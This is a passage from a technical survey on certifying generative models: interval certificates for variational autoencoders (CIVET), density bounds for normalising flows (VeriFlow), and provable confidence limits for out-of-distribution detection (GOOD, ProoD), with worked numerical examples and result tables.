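| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0340 | 0.0216 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
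| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0801 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 |

An all-black image would have an error of about 0.11 on MNIST, so the certificates for the standard network are worthless. CIVET's certificates are useful, and they can't be very loose, because the attacks came within 25% of them in every row. The ordinary error rose by 17% in the mildest MNIST test and by 51% in the harder CIFAR-10 test. All these figures are averages, so an individual image can have a much higher certified error.

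Xu and colleagues also trained FIRE, a VAE with 50 latent dimensions that predicts the radio channel from a base station to a device. When measurements could change by 25% of their average amplitude, the certified signal-to-noise ratio was 13.88 decibels with CIVET, meaning the error has about 4% of the signal's energy, and −2.35 decibels with standard training, meaning the error is larger than the signal. Without any attack, CIVET reached 15.82 decibels and standard training 17.79. A radio attack demonstrated on real hardware gave erratic results. It cut the standard network's ratio to 5.35 decibels when measurements could change by 15%, but only to 14.32 when they could change by 20%, although allowing larger changes can't make the best attack weaker.

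CIVET had lower ordinary errors than Lipschitz-VAEs in all four tests and lower certified errors in three. The exception was MNIST with a perturbation of 0.3, where the certified errors were 0.0507 for CIVET and 0.0486 for the Lipschitz-VAE. However, the perturbations were boxes, whereas Lipschitz-VAEs control Euclidean distance. A corner of a box with radius 0.1 in 784 dimensions is 2.8 away from the centre, nearly ten times the largest margin in the first table. CIVET also lacks the main advantage of Lipschitz-VAEs, which is a guarantee that covers all inputs and can be set by the user in advance.

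Training with three boxes is slow. On CIFAR-10 with 8/255, CIVET took 296 minutes, compared with 45 for standard training and 73 for a Lipschitz-VAE. Training with only the largest box (δ = 0.05) took 86 minutes, but the ordinary error rose to 0.0075 and the certified error to 0.0219. The certified error rose even though the final certificate depends only on that box. This resembles the paradox of certified training, where a tighter loss isn't always better to train on.

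### How the box loses precision

Interval arithmetic adds error in both the encoder and the decoder, as it does in any network. The box adds further error because it combines the most extreme means with the largest standard deviation, even if no single input produces both. Every code outside the box also counts as a failure, even those the decoder handles well.

A symmetric box limits codes on both sides, even when only one side affects the decoder's error. If the error in the one-dimensional example is ReLU(z), only large positive codes produce large errors. In the worst case, the error then stays below 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.92 with probability 95%, while CIVET's box gives a bound of 1.00.

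The larger problem is dimension. The table is for a single Gaussian with equal standard deviations and δ = 0.05, with all lengths in standard deviations.

| Latent dimensions | Half-width of the box | Distance to a corner | Radius of a ball holding 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 32 (CIVET on MNIST) | 3.16 | 17.9 | 6.8 |
| 64 (CIVET on CIFAR-10) | 3.35 | 26.8 | 9.1 |

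The sides of the box grow slowly, but its corners move far from any code the VAE is likely to draw. If the decoder adds up all 64 entries of the code, the random parts mostly cancel, and 95% of the time the sum stays within 15.7 of its mean, measured in standard deviations of a single entry. At one corner of the box, all 64 entries are extreme in the same direction, so the box gives a bound of 215 in the same units.

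Xu and colleagues suggest zonotopes as a more precise shape. Another option is to keep the Gaussian and avoid the box. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) does this to prove how often a neural statistical test detects a given fault. Its network has Gaussian inputs, and CROWN bounds each neuron by linear functions of them. A linear function of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, so the method can bound it below by its mean minus 4.47 standard deviations. The network has 3,200 units with two bounds each, and the chance that any bound fails is at most 2.5%. For the sum of 64 codes, a band of 4.47 standard deviations would be about 36 instead of 215. A refined version counts failures only in the bounds that the final result uses, which allows narrower bands. Applying this to a VAE would still require a way to cover all the distributions that the encoder can produce.

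### Other random generators

CIVET seems to have no direct successor yet. Recent work on random inputs mostly deals with a single distribution, which for a VAE corresponds to a single input x. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that an output falls below any given value, and its bounds converge to the true probability as the resolution increases. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the input space into regions that are provably safe or provably unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper bound. Samples guide the splitting but don't affect the validity of the bounds.

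Such methods would avoid treating every code outside one box as a failure. The number of latent dimensions is again the difficulty, because a verifier can decide only small regions.

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) looks for boxes of latent codes from which a generator provably produces only trajectories that meet a specification. It covers generative adversarial networks, which turn a random code into an output in one pass, and diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it over many steps. Verifying a diffusion model means analysing all its steps as one deep network, so for these models the study used shorter trajectories, few steps, looser specifications and a sampler that adds randomness only at the start. Verification still took considerably longer than for the adversarial networks, and acceptable boxes were harder to find.

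Diffusion models can also describe reachable sets without such a proof. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) trains one on simulated states of a system and uses further samples to set the threshold for including a state in the predicted set. With a chosen confidence, at most a share α of the states at each time step falls outside this set. Like the guarantees of NNV's probabilistic method, this one may not hold if an adversary picks the starting state.

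## Certifying density models

A density model is a network that assigns a probability density to each input, high where the training data are common and low where they are rare. A user may want to certify the density, for example that it doesn't halve anywhere in a box around x0. The model can also define the input set for verifying another network, so that a classifier, for example, only has to behave well on typical inputs. Variational autoencoders suit neither purpose well, because they give only a lower bound on the density of an input.

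### Normalising flows

A density has to integrate to 1 over all inputs, and an ordinary network doesn't ensure this. A normalising flow does. It draws a vector z from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and applies an invertible network F to get x = F(z). The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Kong and Chaudhuri (2020), in *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models*, write as

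log p(x) = log p_base(z) − log |det J(z)|, where z is the vector with F(z) = x.

J is the matrix of F's partial derivatives, and |det J| is the factor by which F multiplies volume near z. If F doubles every length in a plane, it spreads the same probability over four times the area, so the density falls to a quarter.

Most networks aren't invertible, but an additive coupling layer always is. It splits the vector into two parts, leaves the first part a unchanged, and adds a function m of it to the second part b:

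x_a = z_a, x_b = z_b + m(z_a).

An additive coupling layer splits its input into x_a and x_b, leaves x_a unchanged, and adds m(x_a) to x_b. Subtracting m(x_a) from that sum recovers x_b, so m can be any network. The layer preserves volume, so its Jacobian determinant is 1. Later layers split the vector differently so that every coordinate changes at some point.

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, choose the parts of a flow so that verifiers for ReLU networks can handle its log-density. They use ReLU networks for m and a Laplace distribution as the base. Its log-density in d dimensions is

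−|z1| − … − |zd| − d·log 2.

The log-density is the output of an ordinary ReLU network, because the inverse flow is piecewise affine, each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, and the determinant is constant.

### A bound on the density over a box

Take the flow x1 = z1, x2 = z2 + ReLU(z1) with a Laplace base. Inverting it gives z1 = x1 and z2 = x2 − ReLU(x1), so

log p(x) = −|x1| − |x2 − ReLU(x1)| − 1.39.

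On the box of half-width 0.1 around (1, 1), the ReLU is always on and the log-density is −x1 − |x2 − x1| − 1.39. Its maximum is −2.29, at (0.9, 0.9), and its minimum is −2.69, at (1.1, 0.9). The density therefore varies by a factor of at most e^0.4, about 1.49. It is at most 26% below and at most 11% above its value at the centre, 0.092.

An automatic verifier would write |z2| as ReLU(z2) + ReLU(−z2), with z2 between −0.2 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets 0.4, which raises the factor to 1.82. Backward substitution adds the upper lines z2/2 + 0.1 and −z2/2 + 0.1 instead. The z2 terms cancel, leaving 0.2, so the result is exact.

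Bounds on a density also give bounds on a probability. The box has area 0.04, so it contains between 0.27% and 0.41% of the total probability. *Efficient CDF Approximations for Normalizing Flows* (2022) presents a faster way to estimate the probability of a region by adding points along its boundary, but it does not give a proven bound.

### What other flows would change

With a Gaussian base, the log-density contains squares such as −z1²/2 and is no longer piecewise affine. Marabou and other solvers for linear arithmetic can't represent it exactly, although bound propagation could still enclose each parabola between two lines. The range isn't necessarily wider, and in the example it would be [−2.46, −2.24]. But a parabola gets steeper without limit, so the log-density has no global Lipschitz constant. With the Laplace base, the log-density has a Lipschitz constant of 3 in the max norm, which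 holds for every box.

Many flows also scale the second part by an amount that depends on the first. Inverting such a layer means dividing one function of the input by another, which isn't piecewise affine with any base. The stretching also varies from place to place, and according to *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025), this can confound the scores that flows give to anomalies. Consider

x1 = z1, x2 = z2·e^(2·z1)

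with a Laplace base. At the origin, the density is 0.25. At z = (−1, 0), the base density is lower, but the layer squeezes x2 by a factor of e², so the density is 0.68. As z1 becomes more negative, the density along this line rises without limit, even though the flow hardly ever generates such points.

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) bounds the log-density of flows of this type by assuming fixed upper and lower limits on every scale. This proves the log-density is finite, but the bound is much too loose to show that the log-density stays nearly constant over a small box.

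Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that every invertible piecewise affine flow with a Laplace base has a piecewise affine log-density, but this log-density can jump between pieces. For example, the flow F(z) = z + ReLU(z) doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. Its density is 0.5 just to the left of zero and 0.25 just to the right, so no interval around zero can have a certificate with a factor below 2. VeriFlow's layers avoid such jumps because their determinants are constant.

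### How much change to allow

A factor of 1.49 is a sensible tolerance in two dimensions but not for images. With a Laplace base, VeriFlow reached an average log-density of 1,880 on 784-pixel images of digits, or 2.4 per pixel. To estimate roughly how much the density could vary, suppose the pixels were independent Laplace variables with values from 0 to 1 and this average log-density per pixel. The log-density would then have a slope of about 60 in each pixel, so moving every pixel by 0.001 could change it by 47, which is a factor of about 10^20 in the density.

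A change of 47 in log-density is less extreme than it sounds. Under the same assumptions, the log-densities of normal images have a standard deviation of 28, so this change could move an image from the median to roughly the least dense 5%. A tolerance stated in percentiles would mean more to a user than one stated as a factor. Still, a change of 0.001 to the image is invisible, so many images would probably fail a strict stability requirement.

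### Energy-based and diffusion models

An energy-based model has the density e^(−E(x))/Z, where E is a network and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. For a large network, nobody can compute Z exactly. But it cancels when we compare two inputs:

log p(x) − log p(x0) = E(x0) − E(x).

If E is a ReLU network, any of the verifiers in this report can therefore certify how much the density varies. Suppose the running example f is the energy of a model on the square. Its exact range is [0, 2], so the density varies by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0, 4], which only bounds the factor by e⁴, or about 55, because the exponential magnifies any looseness in the range.

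Diffusion models are much harder to certify. Computing their density means following an input through all the denoising steps and adding up how much each step stretches volume. A verifier would have to bound both the input's path and the total stretching over the whole input set.

VeriFlow's construction seems to be the most recent published certificate for the log-density of a flow, and there seems to be no established one for diffusion or energy-based models. The robustness of generative networks is generally neglected, according to the description of the cgan benchmark in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

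In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) certify an anomaly score rather than a density. They train a network v to output −x for each normal input x, and use the length of v(x) + x as the score. They prove that the score is Lipschitz continuous. Its constant is at most L + 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of v, so the guarantee is useful only if L is small. A stable score can still be uninformative. If v learned to return −x for all inputs, every anomaly would score zero, as with an autoencoder that returns its input unchanged.

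### Typical inputs as the input set

A verifier that searches all possible images for a violation tends to find one that looks like random noise, which is of little use to the user. VeriFlow searches only an upper density level set, which contains every input whose density exceeds some threshold.

For a flow with a constant determinant, the density of x depends only on the base density of z. A Laplace base density depends only on |z1| + … + |zd|, so the level set is the image under F of a ball in this norm. If a z drawn from the base distribution falls inside the ball with probability q, the level set contains the fraction q of the flow's samples with the highest density.

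In the two-dimensional example, half of the probability lies in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 1.68. The flow slides the right half of the diamond upwards, which gives a quadrilateral with corners (−1.68, 0), (0, 1.68), (1.68, 1.68) and (0, −1.68). The running example f is convex, so its maximum over this set is at a corner, and its output lies in [0, 3.36].

The same calculation turns a density bound into a percentile. On the box around (1, 1), |z1| + |z2| lies between 0.9 and 1.3, so every point in the box is among the densest 38% of inputs but outside the densest 22%.

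To verify a classifier g on a level set, a verifier analyses g(F(z)) as one network whose input set is the ball. The ball has flat sides, so linear inequalities can describe it. Constant determinants also make the volume of a level set easy to compute. *OneFlow* (2020) uses this property to train anomaly detectors that enclose normal data in as small a region as possible.

These flows are limited because F is continuous and so maps a ball to a single connected set. If the data form two separate clusters, the flow has to connect them by a bridge, and the inputs on the bridge count as typical. Kong and Chaudhuri prove a related result, that another class of ReLU flows can't turn a distribution with two peaks into a standard Gaussian. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit, which should reduce the problem, but they know of no theorem that their architecture can approximate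 every distribution.

### VeriFlow's tests

Abu Zaid and colleagues used digit images of 10 × 10 pixels and classifiers with one to fifteen layers. They first asked whether a one-layer classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a 7 or an 8, and the solver found counterexamples. These were noise when any image was allowed, but looked like sevens and eights when the input set was the densest 1%.

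Comparing running times required a property that holds, so the verifiers Marabou and ERAN each had to prove that the classifier labels as 0 every image that the flow for zeros generates from a given set of latent vectors. As the classifier got deeper, both verifiers still finished within seconds, but Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN. The difference grew as the latent set got larger, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set for which ERAN proved the property in 20 milliseconds.

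Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou's initial bounds on the neurons leave little to resolve on small input sets but more on larger ones. This fits the role of unstable neurons described in earlier sections. The comparison also favours ERAN because it uses an incomplete analysis here, while Marabou uses a complete one.

These proofs covered only part of the densest 1%, because ERAN's analysis starts from a zonotope, and this kind of ball isn't a zonotope in three or more dimensions. That part may have been extremely small. With a Laplace base in 100 dimensions, the ball for the densest 1% has a radius of about 78, and no axis-aligned box inside it contains more than 10^−26 of the probability. Other zonotopes can contain more. Even a proof for the whole level set would leave out 99% of the images the flow generates.

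The input set can contain a larger share of the probability if it doesn't have to be a level set. With a Gaussian base in 100 dimensions, a latent box with half-width 2.7 contains half of the probability, and verifiers accept boxes directly. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* calculates the probabilities of its latent boxes with the same Gaussian formula. But such a box, like CIVET's boxes, includes corners that the flow almost never samples.

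### Whether the densest inputs are typical

Level sets also have corners that random samples rarely land near. In 100 dimensions, the level set holding the densest 1% of probability includes the latent vector (78, 0, …, 0), even though a randomly drawn coordinate typically has a magnitude of about 1. Solvers tend to return such extreme points, and Abu Zaid and colleagues found that these points often decode to images unlike the training data.

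As a partial remedy, Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the Laplace base with one whose radius |z1| + … + |zd| follows a log-normal distribution. This reduces the radius of the densest 1% from 78% to 31% of the median radius. The new base also fit full-size digits best, with an average log-density of 2,013, but it fit all three two-dimensional data sets worst of the three bases. They say that the calibration of level sets has had too little attention.

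The learned density may also be wrong, which is a more basic problem. Flows sometimes assign high densities to images unrelated to the training data, so a level set can contain meaningless images and leave out ordinary ones. One possible reason, given in *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), is that flows may rely on local correlations instead of on what an image shows. Researchers are still proposing remedies, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

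Even the true density doesn't determine which inputs are typical, because the density depends on how we record them. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that an anomaly detector's result shouldn't change under an invertible change of representation, a requirement that density thresholds don't meet. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) uses the change y = e^(−x) to show how much the ranking of inputs by density can change. If a waiting time x has density e^(−x), the density at a wait of 10 is about 22,000 times lower than near 0. If we record y instead, every wait has the same density, because y is uniform between 0 and 1.

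A linear change of units multiplies every density by the same constant, so it does not change ratios or level sets. A certificate that the density varies by a factor of at most 1.49 therefore still holds after a switch from metres to feet, but not after a switch from brightness to its logarithm.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concedes that a guarantee of this kind depends on the quality of the generative model, but notes that users can inspect a counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when verification fails, because a successful proof produces no counterexample.

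### Density far from the training data

A user may also want proof that the density is low on inputs far from the training data. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, prove something like this for a flow that models the output of a ReLU encoder instead of the raw input. Where the density is low, their network gives little weight to its own prediction and falls back on a default. Their theorem states that if we multiply almost any input x by a growing number δ, the density at the encoder's output tends to zero. The argument goes as follows:

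1. The encoder has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex. A ray that leaves a convex region never re-enters it, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region.
2. In that region, the encoder computes Vx + a for some fixed V and a. At δx its output is δ·Vx + a, which moves off to infinity unless Vx is zero.
3. If the rows of V are linearly independent, Vx is zero only on a lower-dimensional set of directions.
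4. A density with bounded derivatives tends to zero at infinity. If it kept returning to some fixed height, each return would add a bump with at least a fixed amount of probability, and the total would exceed 1.

Charpentier and colleagues consider the condition on V realistic for trained networks without constant outputs. The condition fails if the running example is used as the encoder. Along the ray through (−1, 0), both neurons are off and the output is 0 at every distance, so the density never falls. This happens in a quarter of all directions. The condition on derivatives also fails for the scaling layer above, whose density rises without limit.

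The theorem also doesn't give the distance at which the density becomes low. If V shrinks its inputs a thousandfold, the density may stay high until x is thousands of times larger than normal. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that systems usually scale pixel values to a fixed range, which keeps images from getting that large.

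The theorem also does not cover every way of moving away from the data. Within each linear region, the output of an encoder that reduces 784 pixels to 16 numbers does not change along at least 768 independent directions. Moving an image in one of these directions leaves its density unchanged until the image enters another region.

A verifier could directly bound the density over a specific box of abnormal inputs. An encoder followed by VeriFlow's log-density is itself a ReLU network, so the verifier would be computing an ordinary output bound.

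### Guaranteed limits on a classifier's confidence

Some researchers avoid densities and instead bound a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images. The confidence is the highest class probability, which the network computes from its scores. With K classes, it can't be below 1/K.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute an upper limit on the confidence over a box around an image. Interval arithmetic gives the largest possible lead U_kl of each class k over each class l, and then

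confidence ≤ the largest value over k of 1/(e^(−U_k1) + … + e^(−U_kK)).

If a classifier has ten classes and no class's logit can exceed another's by more than 1, its confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9·e^(−1)), or 23%. The training method GOOD reduces such bounds on a large collection of unrelated images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the trained classifier's ten classes, confidence was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.01.

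GOOD computes these bounds for the whole classifier, which limits the choice of architecture. ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) present in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, puts the certificate in a small second network. This network estimates the probability s(x) that the input is familiar, and the system combines it with an ordinary classifier:

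probability of class y = s(x)·(classifier's probability of y) + (1 − s(x))/K.

The classifier's probability is at most 1, so with K classes the confidence is at most 1/K + s(x)·(K − 1)/K. If a verifier proves that s(x) is at most 0.1 throughout a box of inputs, the confidence with ten classes is at most 19% there, whatever the classifier outputs.

ProoD also uses the ray argument. An ordinary ReLU classifier usually becomes more confident far from its training data, because the gaps between its scores keep growing. The last layer of ProoD's second network has only negative weights. Along a ray, the ReLU outputs that feed this layer grow, so the network's score falls, s tends to zero and the confidence tends to 1/K. This requires that those outputs don't stay constant along the ray, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

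The table gives AUROC, as for DiffInt, with low confidence marking an image as unfamiliar. In the last two columns, each pixel of an unfamiliar image may change by up to ε to raise the image's confidence. An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, and interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed lower bound.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ε | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Under attack | Guaranteed |
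|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | Digits | Letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.01 | 77.2% | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
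| ProoD | Animals | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

ProoD is as accurate as ordinary training, and both reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10. Its guarantees are almost exact, since the attacks came within one percentage point of them. But the guaranteed values are poor compared with the 50% that random guessing would score. In the third row, GOOD's true worst case lies between 43.4% and 76.8%, so GOOD may resist attacks better than ProoD, but it is less accurate.

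A deployed system needs a fixed threshold for accepting images. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, ProoD can't guarantee that the system will reject any manipulated unfamiliar ones. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method gives useful bounds of this kind. Both methods also need a suitable collection of unfamiliar images for training.

Franco and colleagues bound a classifier's confidence by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input, as center smoothing does for reconstructions. A diffusion model first removes some of the noise, but the method does not use the model's density. They prove that if the averaged confidence at an image is p, it is at most p + 0.80·k at every input within a certain distance of that image, where k is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a Gaussian has probability p. This distance grows with p.

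This limit exceeds 100% once p is above about 66%. They don't apply it when p is 50% or less, and give such images a score of zero. An unfamiliar image with a confidence of 40% therefore counts as perfectly detected, although a small change might raise that confidence. This means their "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 is not a worst-case guarantee like those in the table. However, their proof supports a more useful bound for a fixed distance that holds for every p. With noise of standard deviation 0.12, a change of Euclidean length 0.01 can raise the averaged confidence by at most 6.7 percentage points.
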